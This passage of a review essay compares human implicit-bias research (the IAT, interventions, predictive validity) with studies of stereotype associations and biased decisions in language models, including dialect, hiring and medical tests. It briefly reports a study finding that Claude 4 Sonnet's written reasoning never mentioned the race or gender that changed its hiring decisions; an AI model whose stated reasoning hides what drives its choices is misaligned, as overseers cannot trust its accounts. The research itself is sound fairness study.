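The paper's opening example involves two Indian castes, the Brahmins, traditionally priests, and the Chamars, whom others long treated as untouchable. A model that refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar to lead a temple committee may still fill the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" with "Brahmin".

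The researchers compared refusals on fill-in-the-blank prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted" or "criminal", and with flattering ones, such as "pure" or "refined". These are averages over the models:

| Kind of group | Refusals, negative | Refusals, flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political affiliation | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Health | 9.4% | 4.4% |
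| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Country | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Language or accent | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The models refused negative descriptions more often than flattering ones for every kind of group, although the difference was tiny for accent and class. When they answered, they chose the stereotypical group almost every time, whether the description was negative or flattering. If a model reserves "pure" for Brahmins, its answer implies that the other castes on the list are less pure, even though it contains no insult.

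Sensitivity to hostile words could explain much of the difference. A model trained to respond cautiously to words like "polluted" and "criminal" will refuse more of the negative prompts even if it cannot recognise stereotypes, but the word "pure" would not trigger a refusal. People may have a similar blind spot. Kumar and colleagues note that people often fail to recognise flattering stereotypes as prejudice.

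The models also rarely refused. Even for race, they refused fewer than one in seven negative prompts. Their near-perfect stereotype scores are less alarming than they look, because the prompt told the model to choose the "most contextually logical" group from a list. Another task asked it to assign roles according to "common societal perceptions". In Devine's terms, these instructions test whether a model knows a stereotype, so a sociologist who rejects the caste system would probably answer "Brahmin" too.

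The detailed results do not support the general claim in the title. If alignment training had redirected bias from direct to indirect tasks, models should have scored higher on the indirect ones. Three of the seven did, but the other four scored higher on the direct tasks. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.85 on direct tasks and 0.47 on indirect ones, where 0.5 means no lean. On an adapted IAT, it followed the stereotype only 7% of the time, despite being invited to use common perceptions.

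When models answered the direct questions about who should get a position or resource, 98% of their choices were stereotypical. Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models refuse these questions but doesn't change what they choose when they answer. But only about 28% of the possible answers to this task counted toward the score, while refusals averaged 16%. The rest must have been off-topic or otherwise unusable, and the score may not represent what the models would have chosen in those cases.

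The study is good evidence that a model's apparent bias depends on the task, and that refusals protect against insults more than flattery. It did not test the models as they were before alignment training, so it cannot show what the training removed, redirected or left in place.

### Changing people's test scores

Some studies of people measure bias before and after an attempt to reduce it. In a comparison of 17 interventions, Lai and colleagues tested five appeals to egalitarian values, and four of them failed to reduce racial bias on the Implicit Association Test. The fifth encouraged multiculturalism but also told participants to think "Black = Good" during the test. This fits one half of the parallel with models, because reminding people of their values did little to change their associations.

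In the 2016 study, Lai and colleagues tested whether the interventions that had worked had lasting effects. In the larger of two experiments, more than 5,000 non-Black students at 17 American universities took a racial IAT before the intervention, immediately after it, and an average of about two days later. The table gives mean D scores for the control group and five of the nine interventions. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for white people.

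| Intervention | Before | Immediately after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Vivid story with a white attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Argument for multiculturalism | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Black faces paired with positive words | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Instructions for faking the test | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

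The control group's score also fell, probably because people get used to the test. Across both experiments and their 6,321 participants, all nine interventions reduced scores immediately, but none had a reliable effect at follow-up. The plan to think "good" came closest to a lasting effect, but Lai and colleagues regard the small effect that remained as a likely false positive. People's answers to direct questions about their racial preferences did not change at any point.

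Lai and colleagues found the largest immediate effect when they told people how to cheat, by slowing down in one pairing and speeding up in the other. They included this as a sham intervention because it presumably leaves the associations unchanged. So even a large fall in an indirect score need not mean that an association has changed. The same caution applies when a model recognises a test and, in some cases, when it scores lower after reasoning.

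The students' indirect scores fell while their direct answers stayed the same. In the aligned Llama 3 70B, the indirect score instead got worse while the direct answers improved. Both results show that direct and indirect measures can change independently, but they don't show that the same intervention has the same effect in people and models.

The fading seen in people has no clear counterpart in models either. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, suggest that changes made in a laboratory may disappear when people return to their usual surroundings, where they keep encountering the old pairings. A model's weights stay the same unless a developer trains it again, so the effect of alignment training does not fade with time, although it can fail to extend to a new kind of question. A short intervention with a student is more like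 an instruction in a prompt, which affects a model only while it is part of the text.

### Do lower scores change behaviour?

Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most of the studies were about relations between social groups, and others covered topics such as addiction. The studies tested many procedures, so the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures indirectly if each has been tested against a common third one.

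Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered indirect scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and those that gave people a goal of overcoming bias lowered them by 0.29. Both effects are small, and the true effects may be smaller, because studies without significant results seemed to be missing from the data. Effects on behaviour were generally weaker, at 0.10 for procedures that directly weakened an association.

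Forscher and colleagues also tested whether procedures changed behaviour *by* changing the indirect score. They found no evidence of this in the 63 studies with enough information to test it. The size of such an effect is roughly the change in the score multiplied by the strength of the link between score and behaviour. The correlation between the two in their data was about 0.09, so even if it were entirely causal, a procedure that lowered the score by 0.3 standard deviations would change behaviour by only 0.027 standard deviations.

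Procedures that made people feel threatened had an effect of 0.39 on behaviour but almost none on indirect scores, so something other than the measured association must have changed the behaviour.

The null result is limited because few studies measured behaviour, most participants were white students, and only 6.6% of the samples had any later follow-up. Some of the behaviours measured may also have had little to do with the association in question. Still, experiments give little support to the popular idea that lowering someone's IAT score will make them treat people more fairly. Researchers who lower a model's association score should likewise test separately whether its decisions have improved.

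### What "suppression" can mean

The parallel between people and models is in their test results. In both, direct answers are a poor guide to indirect ones, and an intervention can change one kind of answer without changing the other. Even if people and models work differently, testing a chatbot only with obvious questions about prejudice can therefore miss bias that indirect questions would reveal.

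The comparison is much weaker as an account of how suppression works, because "suppression" refers to several different things. Devine's participants replaced a stereotypical thought with one they believed, while the people in the photograph experiment noticed race but did not mention it. Llama may have treated "black" as a colour, and the models in the caste example refused some hostile descriptions but accepted flattering ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted a direction from a set of vectors. None of the evidence from models shows a model activating a stereotype and then inhibiting it.

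Researchers could look for inhibition by giving a base model and its aligned version a question that is clearly about people, then estimating from the activations at each layer which answer the model is likely to give. If the stereotypical answer became more likely in the middle layers of both versions, then less likely in the later layers of the aligned version, that would resemble inhibition. Researchers would also have to show that the stereotypical answer returns when they switch off the change in the later layers.

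## Whether an association leads to unequal treatment

Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that lowering people's indirect scores changes their behaviour. But people with higher scores might still treat others less equally, and a score could then serve as a warning even if lowering it didn't change behaviour. A test's *predictive validity* is how well its scores forecast behaviour. Psychologists have disputed the IAT's predictive validity for well over a decade, and computer scientists have had a similar dispute about association scores for language systems.

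### How well the IAT predicts behaviour

To test whether IAT scores predict behavior, researchers give people the test, measure how the same people treat members of a group, and correlate the two. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) describes examples. One study compared racial IAT scores with how far participants sat from a Black person. Another compared Swedish human resources managers' scores on an IAT about obesity and job performance with discrimination in their hiring.

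In the first meta-analysis, *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test: III*, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Answers to direct questions had a higher average correlation, 0.361, but they predicted less well on sensitive subjects, where people may adjust their answers to make a good impression. For attitudes to Black and white people, the average correlation was 0.236 for the IAT and 0.117 for direct questions.

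Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, found a lower average correlation, 0.148, between behaviour and scores on IATs about Black and white people. They concluded that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". A correlation of 0.148 accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.236 for about 6%.

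Most of the gap arose because the two teams counted different correlations, according to Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*. The 2009 team included a correlation only if a familiar theory or the original researchers predicted it. The 2013 team included any correlation with behaviour that arguably measured discrimination. One study, for example, asked participants about a Black person's involvement in academic work. Both teams counted the correlation between the answers and an IAT about race and academics, but only the 2013 team counted the correlation with an IAT about liking Black or white people.

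Oswald and colleagues also included 33 correlations between racial IATs and behaviour towards white people alone, which averaged −0.02. When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the average for race rose to 0.204. Greenwald and Nosek are officers of Project Implicit, which runs the online IAT, but they accept that both sets of rules are justifiable. The stricter 2009 rules suit testing a theory. Someone who wants to know what a racial IAT score predicts in a new situation doesn't know which correlations to expect, so the lower 2013 average may be the better guide.

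In the 2013 data, IATs that measured stereotypes were especially weak predictors of behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.16 for those that measured liking.

### Why the human results vary

Kurdi and colleagues gathered 217 reports with 36,071 participants, covering gender, age, sexuality and illness as well as race. The average correlation between the standard IAT and behavior was 0.10, and this time stereotype tests predicted behavior as well as attitude tests did. But the results varied widely. The researchers estimated that the correlation in a new setting would fall between −0.14 and 0.32 nine times out of ten.

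The group and the type of behaviour explained little of this variation, while the way researchers measured the behaviour made a clearer difference.

| Measure of behaviour | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|
| One rating that compares the two groups | 0.15 |
| Difference between separate ratings of the two groups | 0.13 |
| Behaviour towards the stigmatised group only | 0.09 |
| Behaviour towards the other group only | 0.05 |

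This makes sense because the IAT measures a relative preference. A score for preferring white to Black people should predict the difference in how someone treats the two groups better than it predicts how they treat white people alone.

The average correlation was 0.37 in studies that combined a standard IAT, clearly opposite attributes, a comparative measure of behaviour, a close match in content and a declared focus on prediction. It was 0.02 in studies that scored low on these features. The true difference is probably smaller, because the averages come from only 13 and 6 results, and Kurdi and colleagues selected the features using the same data. Half of all studies had 40 participants or fewer, which is too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43.

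The average correlation between IAT scores and resource allocation, the behaviour closest to allocational harm, was −0.05 and not significantly different from zero. Most of the categories without a significant correlation contained fewer than ten studies, so the result is only weak evidence that no link exists. It also does not support using the IAT to predict how people will distribute money or opportunities.

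A correlation of 0.10 between IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour is too weak to predict much about an individual. If both follow a bell curve, about 53% of people with above-average scores will also discriminate more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that small effects can still matter to society, because they may affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

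### Word vectors and the programs that use them

Researchers who removed bias from word vectors hoped that programs using those vectors would become fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with the WEAT and two kinds of program that were common at the time.

The first kind of program works out which word a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the person screaming is presumably the farmer, but a biased program may link "she" to the nurse. The second kind detects hate speech in tweets. For both, the researchers measured gaps in *precision*, the share of a program's positive answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that it finds. If a program finds 90 of 100 pronoun links that fit a stereotype but only 70 of 100 that go against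 it, the gap in recall is 20 points.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the vectors more or less biased by removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text, or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They avoided Bolukbasi's repair because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves most words with the same neighbours. They then trained a program on each version and correlated the programs' bias with the vectors' WEAT scores.

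The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation in the pronoun task with word2vec. With fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, there was no significant correlation. For English hate speech, the WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers adjusted finished vectors, but negatively when they removed sentences. The Spanish programs showed no general positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

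Even the direction of the bias could depend on the type of word vector. Before any adjustment, the English program's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women when it used fastText, but 4 points lower when it used word2vec.

The technology is now outdated, but the design is stronger than a comparison of systems that happen to differ, because the researchers changed the association themselves and checked whether the program's behaviour changed. In most conditions, they found no consistent change.

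### Matching the test to the decision

The WEAT may have failed on hate speech because its word lists cover subjects like career, family, science and art, which have little to do with whether a tweet is abusive. In the pronoun task, by contrast, moving "she" closer to "engineer" directly helps a program connect the two.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations were then moderate to high for the pronoun task, but still close to zero for hate speech. Matching the word lists to the application test therefore seems to help, but does not guarantee a correlation. Even with vectors that had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program still had a gap of about 0.1 in its F1 score, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

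Results from newer models also depend on the measure and dataset used. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared association scores from five language models with the models' bias in classifying people's occupations from biographies. One variant of the WEAT correlated strongly with that bias, and other measures correlated less strongly. Earlier researchers had found a strong correlation between an internal measure of gender bias and bias in an application, using the same dataset for both. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) used a different dataset for the internal measure, the correlation disappeared, and the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation.

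The evidence for the same idea in people is weaker. Kurdi and colleagues had coders rate how closely each IAT matched the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Identification with science was a close match for plans to take mathematics classes, for example, while racial attitudes were a poor match for smoking. The predicted correlation between IAT and behaviour rose from 0.05 for poor matches to 0.14 for close ones. However, the effect was not significant when the ratings came from a coder who did not know the studies' results.

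As an association test's names, jobs and sentences become more like those in the decision, the test becomes less useful as a shortcut, because it turns into a small sample of the decision itself. An auditor who has all that material could test the decision directly.

### Dialect, jobs and death sentences

The cue that tells a model about a person's group also matters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect instead of names. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English that didn't mention race, and asked about the person who wrote them. In one set, each pair of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". In the other, the meanings differed, because people who speak different dialects often also talk about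 different things. The two sets gave similar results.

The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five strongest stereotypes of Black people in American surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models described African Americans much more positively when Hofmann and colleagues asked about them directly. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern of associations, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot fully explain it.

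The researchers then had the models match occupations to the writers. The models linked speakers of African American English less strongly with jobs in general, and least with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they linked most strongly with the dialect included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. They also sentenced murderers to death significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

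In this study the treatment was consistent with the stereotype, since the models linked the dialect with both stupidity and low-prestige jobs. But the job task is closer to another association test than to a hiring decision, because the models guessed which occupations suited a writer and did not choose between applicants. Hofmann and colleagues also did not test whether the models or texts with the strongest stereotypes had the most biased outcomes.

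The models are old, so the size of these effects may not apply to current ones. The method still shows that tests using names can miss the effects of dialect. In the word lists of Bai and colleagues, surnames typical of Black Americans had almost no effect, so an auditor relying on that result would not have expected a dialect to affect a murder trial.

### Ten models and medical decisions

Jia and colleagues adapted both of Bai and colleagues' tests to medicine. Ten models assigned words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to groups of patients. They also made decisions, such as whether a white or a Black patient was more likely to be "resistant" to treatment. About 66% of the decisions followed the stereotype. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a profile that gave the Black patient a history of "expressed distrust", then used that history as grounds for calling him resistant.

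The two tests often identified different problem areas. Jia and colleagues scored both associations and decisions from −1 to 1. For socioeconomic status, the average association was strong (0.56), but the decision score was only 0.12, meaning 56% of choices followed the stereotype. For religion, the association was weak (0.18), but the decision score was the highest of the six categories at 0.40, or 70% of choices. Jia and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to put medical urgency before a patient's insurance, and that models treat requests for religious accommodation as risky. They did not test either explanation. A hospital that used the association scores to decide what to check would have started with socioeconomic status and given religion low priority.

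Jia and colleagues also checked whether a model's association in one run predicted its decision in the same context. They report in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but their odds ratios were below 1 (0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race), which means that higher association scores went with *fewer* stereotypical decisions. Suppose the odds of a stereotypical decision are 2 to 1 when the association score is 0. With an odds ratio of 0.055, they fall to 0.11 to 1 when the score is 1, so the probability drops from 67% to 10%. In the comparable analysis by Bai and colleagues, the odds more than doubled.

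Jia and colleagues acknowledge the reversal in one passage and suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training, but elsewhere they write that associations lead to biased decisions. An error in how they coded one variable would produce the same figures. Until someone rules that out, the regression is not good evidence for a link in either direction. The finding that many choices followed stereotypes does not depend on the regression.

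### Elite surnames in Chile

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested newer models and separated the association from the decision more fully. It gave eight models ten elite Chilean surnames, typical of wealthy families in Santiago, along with ten common surnames and ten that were rare but not elite. To measure association, it had each model divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige or types of secondary school for a person with a given surname.

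In the decision task, the models scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, and the evidence was the same each time. Positive numbers in the table mean that elite surnames received more prestige points or higher scores than common ones.

| Model | Association (points) | Decision (score points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
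|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

A result that is not statistically significant may just be imprecise. Abdullah X therefore set a threshold in advance, treating effects smaller than 0.10 standard deviations as practically zero, and tested whether the data ruled out anything larger. The data ruled out larger effects for five models. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule them out, and Llama's small advantage for elite surnames was close to the threshold.

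The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so this correlation alone is almost no evidence either way. Hardly any of the models treated the surnames differently, which also makes a correlation hard to detect. The results for Gemini and Claude are more informative because both models linked elite surnames very strongly with status, yet treated the surnames almost exactly equally in their decisions.

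The task may have made equal treatment easy. The main profiles came with explicit weights for each kind of evidence, and Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the resulting ranking. A surname is unlikely to affect a score calculated as a weighted total. Removing the weights did not produce a significant advantage for elite surnames in any model after correction for multiple tests, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the study in English and check whether the answers were stable, but cancelled those tests because the project had spent $7.10, over its $6.75 limit.

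### Hiring decisions that favour Black and female candidates

An association can also wrongly predict which group a model will favor. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, this instruction left almost no difference between groups.

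The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones when given information about Meta. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever the added details led to bias, the bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

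The bias disappeared when the leading models reasoned before answering, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

The models favoured minorities about as much after the researchers removed the phrases in Meta's description of its culture about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases don't seem to be the main cause. The instructions against discrimination might lead models to favour minorities, perhaps by drawing attention to groups that employers have often treated unfairly, but that would not explain why the same instructions had no such effect in the simple task.

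To test whether the models' representations of race and gender contributed to the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations of four open models:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is a direction that separates two groups, for example Black and white candidates, and b is the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The formula moves every candidate to the midpoint. If the midpoint is 2 and a résumé's activations lie at 5, it subtracts 3. This reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1.

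The researchers had found the directions using simple prompts that stated race and gender or indicated them through names. The change also reduced a bias towards résumés that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, instead of Georgetown or Emory. This is good evidence that information about race in the activations affected the decisions. It also shows that a model can use such information to favour a group about which it has negative associations.

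Bai and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in a hiring test where each model chose between two applicants it had invented. Karvonen and Marks used existing résumés and asked for a yes or no on each. Their models were also newer and were told not to discriminate. Neither result is a reliable guide to AI hiring in general. Karvonen and Marks cite another large study with gaps of only 1 to 2 percentage points, and a benchmark that showed bias against men.

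People can show a similar reversal. Replication Index (2019), a blog that has criticised IAT research, discusses two articles reporting this in *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior*. In experiments by Axt and colleagues, participants who accepted or rejected candidates tended to favour Black ones, the opposite of what typical IAT scores would suggest.

Given this reversal, an audit that counts only stereotypical decisions as bias could give a model a good score for rejecting white men because of their race and gender. The reversal also means that a developer who weakens a model's negative association with Black people might leave a hiring gap unchanged or make it larger.

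### Why bias measures disagree

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, argue that researchers have no principled way to choose a bias test, reconcile conflicting results or judge whether a result will apply to real users. They propose a framework called EcoLevels, which is based on a test's level of abstraction and its *ecological validity*, meaning how closely the test resembles the situation of interest.

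On this view, two tests can disagree without either being wrong. A word list is abstract and unlike anything an employer would ask, while a decision about a résumé with a company description is specific and fairly realistic. The résumé test still only partly reproduces real hiring, since Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Conflicting results can show which details of the situation change a model's behaviour.

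Studies of prediction can also disagree because they compare different things.

| Study | What the researchers compare | Link between association and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kurdi and colleagues | people | correlation of about 0.10 |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | versions of word vectors | clearest in one task with one type of vector |
| Bai and colleagues | runs of GPT-4 | odds 2.68 times as high for each point |
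| Jia and colleagues | runs of DeepSeek-Chat | lower odds for each point |
| Abdullah X | eight models | correlation of 0.20, very uncertain |

Kurdi and colleagues compared people, so their result indicates whether people with higher scores discriminate more than others, not how much people discriminate on average. If eight models all favoured men by exactly five points, every model would be biased, but no association score could correlate with that bias. Even a strong correlation across runs of GPT-4 would not show that a model with a higher average score is more dangerous than GPT-4.

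### What an auditor may infer from an association score

A high association score shows that a model links a group with an attribute under the conditions of the test. This may justify concern about representational harm, especially if users will see similar text. It is also a reason to test decisions in which the attribute could matter. But an auditor cannot tell from the score how large any unequal treatment will be, or even which group will benefit.

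A low score doesn't prove fairness either. In the medical study, religion had one of the weakest associations but the most biased decisions. In the pronoun task, a gap remained even when the WEAT score was zero.

To find out whether a model treats people unequally, an auditor has to change only the group a person belongs to, using the prompts, documents and instructions of the actual system. The test should count differences that favor either group. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a difference has to be to matter, because otherwise a small test that finds nothing can look like evidence of fairness.

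Such tests need many cases. If a model invites about half of all applicants to an interview, an auditor needs about 400 independent applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, and nearly 10,000 from each group for a gap of 2 points. Submitting the same résumé under two names usually reduces the number needed, because differences between résumés no longer obscure the effect of the name.

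## The argument from human prejudice to model bias, and the objections to it

Association scores are a poor guide to how a model treats people, yet many writers expect them to be a good one. They usually rely on an argument like this:

1. People associate social groups with certain traits and roles.
2. The text people write carries these associations.
3. Language models learn the associations from the text.
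4. So models have biases of the human kind.
5. So these biases have effects like those of human prejudice.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) presents a recent version of this argument. It starts with errors in human judgement, moves to word vectors and then chatbots, and concludes that newer models show a gap between implicit and explicit bias like the one found in humans.

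The first three claims are empirical and have good evidence. The third is the least certain for current chatbots, because alignment training also changes their answers and developers rarely publish the training text.

The fourth claim does not follow from the first three. Whether models have biases "of the human kind" depends on what "bias" means. If it means only an association, the fourth claim adds almost nothing to the third. If it means prejudice, the first three claims do not establish the fourth, because they are not about attitudes or feelings.

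Writers often shift from one meaning to the other. Lin and Li call the bias in language models "subtle, unconscious, and automatic", but testing a chatbot's answers cannot show that the bias is unconscious. Bai and colleagues were more careful. In an early version of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), they wrote that they did not intend to anthropomorphise the models or use psychology to speculate about the mechanisms behind the models' biases.

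The fifth claim, about effects, needs separate evidence from real decisions, and there the results are mixed.

### Bias without a stated belief

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the best defence of the fourth claim in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020). She argues that human and machine biases can work in the same way even if neither involves a belief about the group. They share a pattern of inputs and outputs, in which the system starts with information about a person and ends with a stereotypical conclusion.

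Her main example is a simple program that predicts whether someone is good with computers. It stores examples of people whose age and ability it already has, finds the five closest in age to a new person, and goes with the majority. Suppose it has these nine examples:

| Age | Good with computers? |
|---|---|
| 24 | yes |
| 31 | yes |
| 38 | yes |
| 58 | yes |
| 66 | no |
| 70 | no |
| 74 | no |
| 79 | yes |
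| 83 | no |

For a new person aged 72, the five nearest people are aged 66, 70, 74, 79 and 83. Four of them are bad with computers, so the program predicts that the new person is too. The program only calculates differences in age. No line of its code states that older people are bad with computers, but it behaves as if it contained that rule. Johnson calls a bias like this "truly implicit".

She then describes people helping an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. One believes that older people are bad with computers and says so. Another sincerely believes that older people are as good with computers as anyone else, but still assumes Jan needs help. Psychologists might say this second helper holds an unconscious belief. Johnson points out that the helper may have no such belief, because her mind may simply compare Jan with people she has met, much as the program does.

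Johnson's later paper, *Varieties of Bias* (2024), extends the account to every kind of inference from incomplete evidence. People, for example, interpret shading on the assumption that light comes from above, so a shaded circle on a flat page can look like a bump. Without some assumption of this kind, neither a person nor a program could learn anything from examples. On this view, a bias is not a fault in itself, and some biases are useful.

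This makes the fourth claim easier to defend but also less alarming, since a model could have the human kind of bias without doing anything wrong. Johnson contrasts her account with Thomas Kelly's, which defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kelly's definition requires a critic to say which norm the model broke. In hiring, the norm might be to treat equally qualified applicants alike. The norm is harder to name when a model writes "Julia" next to "wedding" in a word list, especially if the task seems to ask for typical associations.

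A shared pattern of inputs and outputs also does not show how to correct the bias. Johnson's example is a bias toward seeing men as dangerous. She expects counter-examples to weaken it if it arises in perception, from films and news reports, but arguments to work better if it arises from a belief that all men share a dangerous essence. She also warns that a program and a judge may both rate a defendant as likely to reoffend for quite different reasons. A method that reduces a bias in people may therefore fail on a model with the same bias.

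Johnson doesn't claim that the two kinds of bias are alike in every respect. She accepts that theories of meaning or moral responsibility may give reasons to separate them. A discovery that human bias essentially involves feelings might also give a reason, if machines cannot have feelings.

A further problem is that the pattern of inputs and outputs in models changes with the task, as it did for ethnic surnames between word lists and hiring decisions. On Johnson's account, these different patterns would be separate biases, and each would need its own comparison with people.

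### Features that stand in for a group

A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with membership of a group and can therefore stand in for it. Another of Jan's colleagues never thinks about age but knows that she trusts Fox News, whose viewers have a median age of 65. If he concludes from her trust in Fox News that she is bad with computers, he will tend to reach the same conclusion about other older people.

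Proxies explain why deleting information about race or gender often fails to make a program fair. Suppose a lender serves two postcodes with 1,000 applicants each. In the first, 800 belong to a minority, and in the second, 200 do. A program with no data on ethnicity approves everyone in the second postcode and no one in the first. It therefore approves 20% of minority applicants and 80% of the others.

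Johnson argues that removing the proxies as well creates a dilemma, because many of them carry useful information. A philosophy department that wants to hire fairly might remove names from applications and count publications instead. But women make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty and write about 14% to 16% of published philosophy papers. Counting publications will put women at a disadvantage, while ignoring publications will make it harder to identify candidates who are successful by the usual standards. Those standards may reflect past discrimination, so Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

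One partial remedy is to add examples that break the correlation. If a program learns from past American candidates what a president looks like, feminine clothing will count against a new candidate. It would no longer do so if the examples included enough successful women. Johnson also agrees that decision-makers may need to consider race openly to offset the effect of proxies.

Language models can use a huge number of possible proxies, such as dialect in Hofmann and colleagues' study and college names in Karvonen and Marks's. Johnson's account of proxies therefore has strong support in the case of machines. Her suggestion that human bias resists correction for the same reason is plausible, but she argues for it mainly by analogy.

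### The bias of crowds

Johnson's account compares a model with one biased person. *The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) suggests a different comparison. It argues that indirect tests such as the IAT measure the social environment more than the person who takes them.

Their theory is meant to explain three puzzles. People's scores change a lot within weeks, but the averages of large groups are stable. Young children have about the same average scores as adults, which is odd if the scores reflect attitudes built up over a lifetime. The scores predict individual behavior weakly but differences between places much better. Payne and colleagues propose that a score reflects how easily a stereotype comes to mind at the time of the test, and that this depends largely on a person's surroundings. Children and adults live in the same surroundings, so their averages are similar.

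They tested the idea on data from Lai and colleagues, whose nine interventions had lowered students' racial IAT scores only briefly. Many psychologists took this to mean that students had returned to their old attitudes. In their later reply to critics, *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021), Payne and colleagues report that individual students' first and later scores correlated at only 0.25, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. The campuses had kept their places relative to each other even though the students had not returned to their earlier scores.

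Averaging explains much of the contrast. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 400 students has a standard error of 0.4/√400, or 0.02. A difference of 0.1 between two campuses would be too small to detect by comparing one student from each, but it is five times the standard error of each campus's average.

Payne and colleagues also cite correlations between regional averages and other signs of inequality, such as police use of force and racial differences in health and school discipline. They found higher average bias in counties where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* (Galvan and Payne, 2024) applies this approach to the question of why discrimination has persisted in the United States while openly prejudiced attitudes have declined.

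### People or places?

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, explain the same results by treating implicit bias as a property of individuals rather than places. They argue that tests measure each person's bias badly but averaging cancels the errors, and that some places have higher averages because more biased people live there.

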